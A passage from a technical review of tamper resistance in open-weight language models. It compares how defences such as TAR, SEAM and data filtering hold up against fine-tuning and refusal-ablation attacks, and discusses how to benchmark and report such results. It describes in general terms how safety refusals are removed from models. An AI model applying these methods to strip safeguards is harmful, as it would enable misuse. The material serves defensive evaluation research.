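| Average WMDP-Bio accuracy after attack | 31.3% | 35.2% |

The average rose by only about four percentage points, even though the attacks were generally shorter. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the later one comes from the corrected model and averages three runs of each attack.

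Even the narrower claim has large exceptions. In Tamirisa and colleagues' revised results, four of the 26 attacks raised biosecurity accuracy to between 60% and 68% within 500 steps. Two of them used low-rank adapters, a weakness that Tamirisa and colleagues had predicted in the preprint future work could easily fix, but the revised paper still reports accuracies of 68% and 62%. The other two made smaller updates than any of the simulated attacks in TAR's training, which fits the explanation that TAR depends on early updates being too large.

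### Removing refusals without fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues attacked these defences with fine-tuning, which the defences were designed to resist. In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues used refusal ablation, which requires no training.

The researchers trained their own TAR and SEAM versions of Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions. Ablation raised the attack success rate from 2% to 73% for SEAM and from 5% to 26% for TAR. For the undefended model, it rose from 13% to 85%. The researchers may not have tested the strongest versions of the defences. For example, the simulated attacks in their TAR training lasted 4 to 16 steps, compared with 64 in the original.

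As with the undefended model, the figures after ablation use the best result from 96 edited copies for each request, which can make weak edits look powerful. If each copy independently had a 4% chance of complying with a request, at least one of the 96 would comply with probability 1 − 0.96⁹⁶, or 98%. In practice, the copies tend to succeed on the same requests, so taking the best result raises the figure by less than this.

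The researchers therefore also measured how often an attacker could succeed with fewer copies. They either picked the edits at random or chose the ones that worked best on a separate set of requests. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

| Requests | Defence | No edit | 1 random edit | 20 random edits | 1 chosen edit | 10 chosen edits | All 96 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 4 | 39 | 58 | 70 | 73 |
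| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 5 | 19 | 6 | 15 | 26 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 4 | 49 | 84 | 96 | 96 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 13 | 52 | 30 | 52 | 68 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 5 | 56 | 8 | 93 | 93 |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 30 | 66 | 40 | 61 | 77 |

Even a few well-chosen edits can break SEAM. A single one unlocked 58% of the BeaverTails requests and 84% of those in AdvBench, another set of harmful requests. On HarmBench, a single chosen edit did poorly, but five reached 90%. An attacker can select the best edited copies once and then use them for every request.

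TAR held up better. On BeaverTails, one chosen edit had almost no effect, and ten raised the rate only to 15%. Kuo and colleagues suggest that TAR's training separates harmful requests from harmless ones more clearly inside the model. Some of the apparent resistance may also come from damage to the model, since a damaged model may fail to give a harmful answer because it fails to give a good one. Their TAR version scored 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 68.0% for the original model and 63.0% for SEAM. After a single ablation edit, its answers to ordinary instructions also became less similar to reference answers, while those of the original model and SEAM became more similar.

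The table's rates for TAR after all 96 edits, 68% on AdvBench and 77% on HarmBench, conflict with the paper's main results, which give 62% and 33%. The table and the main results agree for SEAM. The higher HarmBench figure for TAR is more plausible, because five random edits reached 52% in the same experiment, and all 96 edits cannot have a lower rate than five of them.

The BeaverTails result for TAR is uncertain for another reason. In a later experiment with different BeaverTails questions and a different automatic judge, ablation succeeded 83% of the time against TAR, up from 26%, and 98% of the time against SEAM, up from 73%. The change of judge probably accounts for some of the increase, so TAR's advantage over SEAM on this benchmark may be much smaller than it first appeared.

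TAR's resistance also depended on the underlying model. Among versions with one to two billion weights, the rate after ablation was 16% for Llama, 26% for Qwen and 76% for Gemma. With SEAM, the small Qwen model resisted ablation fairly well, at 16%, but supplying the first few words of its answer raised the rate from 1% to 34%. Combining the two methods raised it to 63%. Testing that model with ablation alone would have made the defence look much stronger than it was.

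*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026), by a second group of researchers, reached a similar conclusion about attacks without training. It covers three open-weight models, including a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard. Refusal ablation substantially increased harmful responses, as did malicious system prompts combined with a pre-written start to the answer.

### ART: practising against ablation

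Kuo and colleagues also proposed a repair called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). Like TAR, ART trains the model against simulated attacks, in this case refusal ablation. During training, the developer computes the refusal direction in each layer and finds the layer where removing it makes harmful answers most likely. The training then changes the original weights so that a copy with that direction removed becomes worse at producing those answers. A second loss term keeps the unedited model's responses safe.

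The table shows attack success rates on BeaverTails for a Gemma model with one billion weights.

| Model | Ablation, without ART | Ablation, with ART | Ablation and pre-written start, without ART | Ablation and pre-written start, with ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other defence | 93% | 49% | 96% | 67% |
| SEAM | 80% | 64% | 76% | 68% |
| TAR | 76% | 55% | 66% | 56% |

ART made the attacks less effective in every case, but about half or more of the harmful requests still succeeded. It also made the otherwise undefended model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none. Mistaken refusals rose from 3% to 9% for SEAM but fell from 13.5% to 5% for TAR.

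On Llama 3.1 8B, ART alone cut the success rate of ablation from 99% to 65% but had no effect on fine-tuning attacks, which succeeded about 77% of the time with or without it. Combining ART with TAR gave the best overall protection, with success rates of 67% for ablation and 43% for fine-tuning, compared with 83% and 50% for TAR alone. These tests used the same kind of ablation that ART trains against, so they don't show how well ART would resist an attacker who finds the direction in another way. Kuo and colleagues call ART an initial approach and conclude that robust open-weight safety will probably require removing the harmful knowledge itself.

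### The developers' defence of their methods

Tamirisa and colleagues claim only that TAR resists fine-tuning, and SEAM's threat model likewise concerns attackers who fine-tune. The success of refusal ablation therefore reveals a gap in what the methods cover, but it doesn't contradict their developers' claims. That limit matters little to an attacker, however, who can choose ablation because it takes less compute.

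The re-tests also found failures within the defenses' stated limits. RepNoise's developers had warned that large step sizes could defeat it, but Qi and colleagues broke it with step sizes from the original tests. They also broke TAR with 1,000-step attacks, which the preprint's threat model covered. TAR's revised threat model covers only attacks of up to 500 steps, so these attacks don't refute the newer claim, but the four successful attacks in TAR's revised results count against it.

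SEAM did poorly against fine-tuning as well. Kuo and colleagues fine-tuned several defended models on mostly harmless examples mixed with some harmful ones. The attack success rate was 77% for the undefended model, 76% for RepNoise and 73% for SEAM. SEAM's developers had said an attacker would end up with either a safe model or a useless one. Kuo and colleagues did not report the model's general ability after this attack, but a useless model would be unlikely to give harmful answers to 73% of requests. They trained their own version of SEAM on different data, so a better-trained version might do better.

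TAR's developers cleaned the contaminated data, fixed the bug that had limited the order of the training examples, reran their attacks with different seeds and weakened their claim. The corrected model did resist the change of prompt format. But it remained vulnerable to longer attacks and scored under 5% on school mathematics, so it was still unsuitable for release.

The remaining argument for an imperfect defence is that it can still make attacks take more work. Qi and colleagues accept that this may be true in some cases, and TAR provides some evidence for it. In the fine-tuning comparison by Kuo and colleagues, TAR lowered the attack success rate from 77% to 50%. Tamirisa and colleagues found that an attack on an ordinary unlearning method needed fewer than 20 steps to bring the model's error down to a level that often means the knowledge has returned. If reaching that level takes 1,000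 steps against TAR, the attacker needs at least 50 times as much training.

That is a large relative increase from a very low starting point. Qi and colleagues ran their attacks on four data-centre GPUs, which many companies and university groups can rent. The developer needed more resources, since TAR's training involved 48,000 simulated attack steps. Much of the attacker's initial effort was also expert work to find out why some attacks failed, which later attackers don't have to repeat once the explanation is published. The re-tests provide little evidence that RepNoise or SEAM lastingly increases the resources an attacker needs.

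## How to test tamper resistance so that the result can be trusted

TAR and RepNoise withstood the attacks their developers ran but failed when other researchers changed the seed, the trainer or a few settings. A test that tries only one version of each attack can therefore make a weak defence look strong. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to compare models and defences. It tries many versions of each attack and reports the most harmful result that still leaves the attacker with a useful model.

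### The TamperBench score

Suppose a tester applies attack *a* with settings *s* to model *M* and gets the altered copy *a*ₛ(*M*). Let *H* be a model's harmfulness, measured with StrongREJECT, and *U* its accuracy on MMLU-Pro. The worst-case score is

max{*H*(*a*ₛ(*M*)): *a* in *A*, *s* in *S*, *U*(*a*ₛ(*M*)) ≥ 0.9 *U*(*M*)}

where *A* is the set of attacks and *S* the settings the tester tried. The condition at the end excludes every copy that lost more than 10% of the original model's accuracy.

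For each combination of model and attack, a search program runs 40 trials. In each trial, it picks settings such as the step size and the number of updates, tampers with a fresh copy of the model, and measures the copy's harmfulness and accuracy. It uses the results to pick more promising settings for the next trial. The program optimizes only for harmfulness, and the researchers later discard the copies that broke the accuracy limit. Some of the 40 trials may therefore produce models too damaged to count, and a search that applied the limit from the start might find more harmful copies that stay within it.

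Eight of the nine attacks fine-tune the model. Two of these use harmless text and represent accidental tampering. The other six use openly harmful examples, harmful examples in another language, or examples that teach the model to respond to a jailbreak. The ninth attack disturbs the activations at the model's input. It takes seven to eight times as much computation as a fine-tuning attack, so the researchers ran it with fixed settings instead of searching for settings. For the 21 models in the main comparison, the search comes to 21 × 8 × 40 = 6,720 fine-tuning runs.

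### Why the accuracy limit matters

Qwen3-8B answered 59% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly before any tampering, so a tampered copy had to score at least 53% to count. Without that limit, the most harmful copy that Hossain and colleagues produced by fine-tuning all the weights scored 18%. The questions have ten options, so guessing would give about 10%. A model this damaged may comply with every harmful request, but it is unlikely to give an attacker correct help with anything difficult. StrongREJECT can miss this problem because its grader doesn't check whether an answer is right.

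Across 48 combinations of model and attack, the change in MMLU-Pro accuracy and the change in harmfulness had a correlation of only −0.39, so testers can't infer one from the other.

The 10% limit is a judgement, and it affects the results. In an earlier version of the study, raising the limit to 20% made three Qwen3 models and one defended Llama model clearly more harmful. The measurement is also imprecise. With 560 questions, a score of 59% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, while the permitted loss is only 5.9 points. Sampling error could easily put a copy near the limit on the wrong side of it, although testers can reduce this error by using the same questions before and after the attack.

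MMLU-Pro is also a poor measure of some specialised skills. In the same 48 combinations, changes in its score did not correlate with changes on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills such as designing protocols and interpreting figures. Someone testing a model for biological misuse would therefore need a separate limit on the loss of biology skills.

### Worst cases and averages

All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74, and the 32B and 70B models in the preliminary checks were no more resistant, so these scores do little to distinguish one model from another. Hossain and colleagues also average each model's scores over the malicious attacks, which gives some idea of how many attacks a person might have to try before one works. Training a raw model to be an assistant lowered this average from 0.75 to 0.62 for Qwen3-4B but raised it from 0.57 to 0.74 for the smallest Llama model.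 After tampering, the Llama assistant refused less often than the raw version (12% of requests compared with 20%), and its harmful answers were more specific.

After malicious tampering, the raw Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights had an average overall score of 0.76 and the one with 8 billion averaged 0.84, although they refused about equally often. A developer who published only the overall score could present the small model's vaguer answers as a safety feature, so the refusal rate needs to appear next to it.

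### Defended models

The comparison included five defended versions of Llama 3 8B, all with weights that the defences' developers had published. The first three used TAR, circuit breakers and latent adversarial training, respectively. The fourth used ReFAT, which simulates refusal ablation during training, and the fifth used Triplet, which extends circuit breakers by also grouping the activations for harmful requests together.

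Only TAR made refusals noticeably more durable. After malicious tampering, the TAR model refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model, and its average harmfulness score was 0.41 rather than 0.76. But at least one attack still pushed its harmfulness score above 0.74.

TAR also scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, while the other defended models scored at least 40%. In 22% of its answers, the TAR model didn't give the letter of an option as instructed. With a grader that also accepted answers in words, the score rose to 24%, so most of the gap came from wrong answers.

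This exposes a weakness in how TamperBench sets its limit. Because the limit is relative, a tampered TAR model had to keep only about 16% accuracy to count as useful, and some of its low average harmfulness may come from damage the defence had already done. A reader needs to know how much ability the defence removed and how much more the attack was allowed to remove.

Results for the defence Triplet show how much a ranking can depend on the attacks used. In a workshop abstract, Hossain and colleagues described Triplet as often the most robust defence and the one that best preserved a model's abilities. The earlier full version of the paper supported this with an average harmfulness score 0.25 below the undefended model's, although the worst-case score was only 0.01 lower. The final version used stronger attacks, which, for example, no longer hid harmful examples among harmless ones. Triplet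 then averaged 0.70, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. The two versions may have used different graders, so the size of the decline in Triplet's advantage is uncertain. But the earlier worst-case score already indicated that an attacker could get past the defence.

### Booster and the weakened attack

Defences can do much better against a weaker attack. Hossain and colleagues tested this with Booster, a method that simulates a single step of harmful training and penalises the progress that the step makes. To the usual training objective it adds

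*λ*[*L*(*θ*) − *L*(*θ*′)]

where *L* is the model's error on harmful answers, *θ* its current weights, *θ*′ its weights after the simulated step, and *λ* the strength of the penalty. If the step would lower the error a lot, the bracket is large, and training changes *θ* to make it smaller.

Researchers weakened an attack on Qwen3-8B and searched over 30 versions of the Booster defence for the one that resisted it best. That version cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07, but none of the defences they tested withstood the attack at full strength.

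A drop from 0.56 to 0.07 is among the best results for any defence against tampering, and it suggests that developers may be underrating some methods because they use them with poor settings. However, during the search, every version of the defence faced the attack settings that had worked best on the undefended model. An attacker who studied the defended model and searched again for the best attack settings might do better.

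### Accidental and deliberate tampering

A company that fine-tunes a model to answer customers' questions chooses settings that suit the task and has no reason to look for the version that refuses least. To assess the risk from ordinary fine-tuning like this, a tester needs to know how harmful the model becomes on average and how much that varies between tasks. The constrained maximum is the right measure for attackers, because they look for the most harmful version.

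TamperBench reports the most harmful copy that passes the accuracy limit, even when it fine-tunes a model on harmless text. In that case, the score overstates how harmful a typical well-meaning user's model would be. The scores can still help compare models. In the earlier version of the study, Qwen3-8B averaged 0.34 over the two harmless attacks, while the Llama 3 8B models averaged between 0.41 and 0.62.

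Accidental damage can be severe even without a search. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes models with extra safety training that fulfilled none of the requests in HEx-PHI, a standard set of harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned these models on 100 harmless examples. Even when they picked the examples that conflicted least with the safety training, the attack success rate rose above 52% in every case. Screening the data can reduce the damage, but keeping the refusals intact also requires other protection.

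A defence like Booster could help refusals survive ordinary fine-tuning, but the evidence so far is indirect, because resistance to a weakened attack doesn't prove that they will. Another method, RSN-Tune, aims specifically to prevent accidental damage by training only the parts of a model that respond to harmful requests. Hossain and colleagues tested it with both their own code and the original code, and found no evidence of a benefit with either.

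Developers should therefore make separate claims about the two risks. To show that a defence prevents accidental damage, a developer would have to test it on a range of harmless tasks and confirm that the model still learns them.

### Measuring the whole course of an attack

TamperBench measures each copy after fine-tuning ends. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, measure it repeatedly during fine-tuning. They argue that a model that stays safe for 400 steps resists tampering much better than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up equally harmful.

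Their tests concern hazardous knowledge. They define safety *S*(*t*) as the share of WMDP-Bio questions the model gets wrong after *t* training steps, and capability *C*(*t*) as its average accuracy on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral, or TRI, is

∫₀ᵀ *S*(*t*) · *C*(*t*) d*t*

where *T* is the length of the attack, in this case 500 steps. The published scores all lie below 1, so they are evidently averages over the attack, with the integral divided by *T*.

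Multiplying safety by capability at each moment prevents a model from scoring well by being safe at one time and capable at another. Suppose safety is 0.8 and capability is 0.2 during the first half of an attack, and the values are reversed during the second half. Each averages 0.5, so multiplying the averages gives 0.25. But the product at every moment is 0.16, which better describes a model that was never both safe and capable.

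Dahlgren and Muhamed tested 11 models with four fine-tuning attacks, measuring the models every 100 steps. Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini came first with 0.358, although it has no special defence against tampering. TAR came last with 0.145 (0.161 in the paper's text). Circuit breakers scored 0.297 and latent adversarial training 0.321, compared with 0.316 for an undefended Llama 3.1 8B.

These differences are too small to rank most of the models. Changing the number of examples per update shifted the undefended Llama model's score by 0.022, more than four times the gap between its score and that of the version with latent adversarial training. Each test used only 100 questions, so a single accuracy score near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

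The TRI has a more basic problem as a measure of resistance, because it doesn't compare a model with its own starting point. A model that always had the hazardous knowledge, with a steady safety of 0.4 and capability of 0.8, would score 0.32 without resisting anything, which is about what the undefended Llama model scored.

TAR's average safety was 0.917, so it answered only about 8% of the hazardous questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%. Its average capability, 0.144, was also below the level of guessing. The model probably often failed to give a valid answer, as it sometimes did in TamperBench, and every such failure raises the safety score. Multiplying safety by capability corrects for this, which explains why TAR can have the lowest average harmfulness of the defended models in TamperBench but the worst score in TamperTest.

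The TRI and a worst-case score are therefore useful for different kinds of attacker. The TRI is higher when a model stays safe for longer during an attack, which matters if the attacker has little computing power. But it averages over the attack and uses fixed settings. Real attackers can save copies of the model throughout the training and keep the best one. A long period of safety only delays them, so the worst-case score is closer to the result they would get.

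### How long the attack continues

Measuring every 100 steps can also miss the point at which a model starts to fail. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which harmless fine-tuning caused a sharp drop in refusals within five steps, and others in which models stayed stable for several steps and then failed quickly.

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, took 21 measurements during each attack, most of them early on, and continued to step 3,375. They tested six defences on four models with three step sizes, and in all 72 attacks the defended model was more harmful at the end than at release. StrongREJECT scores rose by 0.372 on average, with increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama 3.1 8B with the largest step size, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528.

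One defence, VAA, did hold on one model, Zephyr 7B, whose harmfulness never rose above 0.069. But the defended model's general ability score started at 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended model, and ended at 0.378 with the largest step size. Zloczower and colleagues note that three passes through the data is a limited attack, so they can't tell whether VAA would survive a longer one.

Full curves can show results that are not visible in the final score. When the researchers attacked VAA on Qwen3-8B with the largest step size, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while general ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, so an attacker would stop before the end. With a defence called CTRAP on Zephyr, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 and general ability fell by 13%, from 0.574 to 0.501. A strict 10% limit on lost ability would exclude the final copy, although an attacker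 might still want it.

Zloczower and colleagues recommend running exactly the same attack on an undefended model for comparison. They also cite a check from earlier security research, which is to double the length of the attack and see whether it becomes more successful. If it does, the original test was too short to support a claim about how well the defence holds.

### What a usable report must state

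A claim about tamper resistance is useful only if it states its limits, as the TL-15 rating for safes does. The first limit to state is the attacker's budget of training steps, computing power and data. Data can matter as much as time. When Hossain and colleagues increased the number of harmful examples in one attack on Llama 3.1 8B from 64 to 3,000, the best harmfulness scores rose from about 0.63 to about 0.7.

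The report also has to list the families of attack used. TamperBench's nine attacks don't include refusal ablation, which defeated the SEAM models that Kuo and colleagues tested, so even a good TamperBench score wouldn't show that a model resists it. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* recommends testing a model before release with prompts and with changes to its activations and weights.

A worst-case score can only stay the same or rise as testers add trials, so it means little unless the number of trials is reported. If 1 in 100 combinations of settings breaks a defence, 40 random trials have a 67% chance of finding none that do (0.99⁴⁰). A guided search should do better, but only if the results of failed trials help it find settings that work. For the same reason, testers should also report the number of random seeds and the attacker's best result across them. Zloczower and colleagues used a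 single seed for each attack, so their figures probably understate what repeated attempts could achieve.

The report should state which test measures utility, the largest drop in utility allowed during the attack, and the drop that the defence itself caused.

Finally, readers need to know who ran the test. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, who found that research on defences often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while tests by other teams supported only several hundred. This gap can arise without dishonesty, because people who build a defence tend to test the attacks they had in mind when they designed it, and an outside team is more likely to try other attacks.

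A developer could then report, for example, that an outside team fine-tuned the model in eight ways for up to 1,000 steps, trying 40 groups of settings for each way and five seeds for each group, or 1,600 runs in all. The developer could add that no copy that kept at least 90% of the undefended model's accuracy scored above 0.2 for harmfulness, while the undefended model reached 0.9 under the same attacks. A company choosing a model to adapt could rely on that claim and also see that the team never tried refusal ablation.

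## Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

The defences described so far all start with a model that has already learned the dangerous material. A developer can instead leave the material out of the main training, or pretraining, so that the model never learns it.

Refusal ablation or training on a few compliant answers might make a filtered model willing to answer, but the answers would be of little use. To get useful ones, an attacker would have to find accurate texts on the subject and train the model on them. Casper and colleagues see pretraining as the natural stage to intervene, because models acquire most of their core knowledge then and it is hard to remove later.

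### The Deep Ignorance filter

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch to measure how well filtering works. Each has 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 500 billion tokens from web pages, then 50 billion from a mix with more science and more examples of instructions. The main models differ only in which documents the researchers removed to keep out the biology knowledge that WMDP-Bio tests.

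The full filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from papers on the target subjects. Documents with fewer than two of these terms go straight into the training data, as about 92% of the web pages did. A small classifier then estimates how likely each part of the remaining documents is to contain target knowledge. The researchers set the threshold at about 1%, accepting many false alarms to miss very little.

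In a test that included web pages, the word list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. The "strong filter" skips the classifier and discards everything the list flags, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the first part of training and 9.36% in the second. The "weak filter" does the same in the first part but uses the classifier in the second, where it removed 4.96%. Applying both stages to all the data required the most computation of any version, but added only 0.83% to the computation needed for training.

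### Scores before and after fine-tuning

A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always choosing the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, the testers don't show the model the options side by side, but check which answer it assigns the highest probability. The table gives percentages before any attack. Guessing would yield 25% on both biology tests.

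| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| Biology, options not shown together | 36.3 | 26.8 | 24.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9 | 44.8 | 43.2 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 57.9 | 55.5 |

Filtering removed nearly all of the model's advantage over guessing on the second biology test and about half on the multiple-choice test. Some of the remaining advantage may come from knowledge of ordinary biology, or from clues in the answer options that the researchers failed to eliminate.

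The researchers then fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers on the test's subjects. Biology scores rose for every model. *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account by EleutherAI, the research group that trained the models, reports that the filtered models still scored noticeably below the unfiltered one after this attack. A model protected by circuit breakers instead of filtering returned to the unfiltered level after a small amount of tampering. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a difference of more than tenfold.

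Fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles unrelated to biology also undid the circuit breakers but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. To check whether the filtered model scored lower only because it had too little training on the multiple-choice format, O'Brien and colleagues trained it and an unfiltered model on ordinary multiple-choice questions. The filtered model's biology score rose from 33.9% to 35.8% and the unfiltered model's from 43.6% to 45.6%, so the gap barely changed. Their MMLU scores fell by 3.2 and 2.1 points, respectively.

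Ten thousand steps is far more than the few hundred that other defences withstand, but it isn't much for an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to get, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. EleutherAI therefore claims resistance rather than robustness, and hopes this is enough against people who lack data.

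The attack is cheap for anyone who already has the data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the cost of one such run at about $50 in rented computing and conclude that undoing the filter would cost less than $100. The filtered models had not fully caught up by the end of the original attack, so a complete recovery may cost more than $50. Even so, a cost of this order is far below what most organisations would notice.

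### Information supplied in the prompt

A model that lacks a fact can still use it when somebody provides it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions based on research paper abstracts. Without the abstracts in the prompt, the filtered models did little better than guessing, but with them they came close to the unfiltered model. A search tool could have the same effect by fetching the right page.

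Circuit breakers helped here because they disrupt the model's processing of the subject wherever the information comes from, but fine-tuning removes them. None of the defences the researchers tested, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

How much this weakness matters depends on what the attacker can find. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who can look up the information don't need the model to find it. But they may still need help understanding and applying it, which a capable model could provide. The same weakness could be useful in a hosted service, because the provider could connect a filtered model to a restricted database for trusted users only.

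Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested two smaller models from another team, one of them trained on data with toxic and harmful text removed. The filtered model resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered one, and it was more vulnerable to prompts containing many examples of harmful answers. They suggest that a model doesn't need rare facts to be abusive or to comply with a request, so removing documents can't prevent either.

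Training the model partly on biology papers rewritten to contain errors produced no convincing improvement over filtering alone. The errors were expected to make the model harder to teach, but its biology scores went up on several tests.

### Halving the data in gpt-oss

OpenAI tried a milder measure on its open-weight model, gpt-oss, cutting several biology-related datasets to about half their size, and got a less encouraging result. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general abilities that was trained without the same cut. They trained both models to stop refusing and expected o4-mini to do better on biology, but the two scored about the same.

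Randomly discarding half the documents in a dataset removes few facts entirely. If a fact appears in five documents, the chance that all five disappear is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. A filter that finds 98% of the relevant documents would have a 0.98⁵, or about 90%, chance of removing all five if its misses were independent. A widely repeated fact could survive even that filter, but specialised knowledge often appears in only a few places.

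Comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini also gives only a rough measure of filtering's effect, because they are different models rather than copies of one model trained on different data. OpenAI had separately filtered gpt-oss's data for hazardous material, so the result is little evidence about thorough removal. Wallace and colleagues conclude that their filtering brought no "easy wins", but add that attackers might not gain much from putting the biology data back either.

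Anthropic's result lies between the two. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the data before training models from scratch. Filtering reduced the models' margin above random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, so a margin of 30 points, for example, would fall to about 20. It did not affect useful abilities.

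In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien welcomed Anthropic's result but found the positive findings harder to reconcile with OpenAI's, and called for public research on how filtering works at larger scale. One reply suggested that a model that knows a lot of chemistry and biology should be able to work out some of what the filter removed. The Deep Ignorance models are too weak to settle this. Even the unfiltered one scored 43% on the harder set of biology questions, compared with 65% for Llama 3.1 8B.

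### Filtering at larger scale

Current open-weight models are far bigger than the Deep Ignorance models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one with 501 billion weights, about 73 times as many, trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, about 43 times as many. If 0.1% of those tokens were hazardous, a filter that caught 98% of the hazardous text would still let through 476 million tokens, more than O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their models. Text scattered through pretraining probably teaches a model less than the same text in a concentrated attack, but nobody has measured the difference at this scale.

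Smaller experiments have had more encouraging results. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and tried to keep them from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology. They used medicine as a substitute for dangerous subjects because models this small show no measurable ability on those subjects. Their best method hides individual medical tokens instead of discarding whole documents, so a news article can lose two sentences about a disease and keep the rest.

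At the largest model size, a model trained on data filtered this way needed about 7,000 times as much training computation as an unfiltered model to predict medical text equally well. Removing whole documents instead reduced this gap to about 30 times. Both effects grew with model size. Even a poor classifier could work well if the developer set a low threshold for removing text and had enough computing power to make up for the lost data.

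The model trained with some tokens hidden still learned to refuse questions about the missing material. After the same refusal training, it declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more ordinary requests. The model trained with whole documents removed did worse and also refused many ordinary requests.

### How quickly the knowledge returns

The advantage shrinks once an attacker starts fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text their models with 1.8 billion weights needed to catch up with an unfiltered model. The model with hidden tokens needed 13 times as much as one that had undergone unlearning, and the model with whole documents removed needed only 1.5 times as much. An attacker doesn't have to repeat pretraining, because the filtered model has already learned language and the neighbouring science.

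Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to slow relearning. They also removed medical documents, but after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which raised the model's error on medical text. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model had to train on before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

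| Weights | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

DETER's advantage over document filtering grows from 3-fold to 20-fold, with little effect on general text. But the amounts of training text are tiny. The largest filtered model caught up after the equivalent of about 16 papers, and the one with DETER after about 340, based on the average of about 6,200 tokens per paper in O'Brien and colleagues' attack.

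These numbers look much worse than the 305 million tokens in Deep Ignorance, but the two studies measure different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style long before it can answer hard questions about them. In Glarou and Jaggi's longest attacks, the DETER models remained worse on medical questions than models with filtering alone, even after catching up at predicting papers. By the end, though, the DETER models were no worse than models with token filtering.

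Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI, found that the effects of filtering wore off quickly in a different kind of model, the protein language model. These models learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, and their developers often publish the weights. The researchers trained models with up to 3 billion weights on data that excluded viral proteins. The largest filtered model became clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but stayed about as good on other proteins.

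Fine-tuning on the missing data restored the lost performance almost completely. The most expensive case cost between $47 and $79 in computing and used less than half a per cent as much computation as pretraining, by the standard estimate of six operations per weight and token. The cost rose with the size of the model. In one of the tests it also rose as a share of the pretraining cost, whereas Rathi and Radford saw the opposite in language models.

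Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) raise another challenge, using the Deep Ignorance models themselves, in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They rescaled some of the weights so that the changes cancelled out. The model gave the same answers but responded differently to training, much as in SpecDef. They then fine-tuned each version on part of WMDP-Bio and tested it on the rest. The table gives accuracy in per cent after about 300 updates, averaged over three runs.

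| Model | Questions used in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Strong filter, as released | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Strong filter, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3 | 54.0 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may have "little to no tamper-resistance effect" once rescaling is taken into account. They also construct an example in which a model contains no information about the harmful answers and still learns them in a single step. The example shows that, in general, a lack of information in a model does not guarantee that the model will be slow to learn it.

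The table doesn't fully support their conclusion about the Deep Ignorance models. The rescaled filtered model still scored six points lower on new questions than the unfiltered model as released, although three runs are too few to be sure of the difference. The experiment rescaled only the filtered model, but rescaling might also speed up the attack on the unfiltered one. The attack was also short and used the simplest training algorithm, and rescaling may matter less with others. The experiment does show that the number of steps an attack takes depends partly on how the developer happened to scale the weights, so the step count is an unreliable measure of what the model has failed to learn.

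### Cybersecurity

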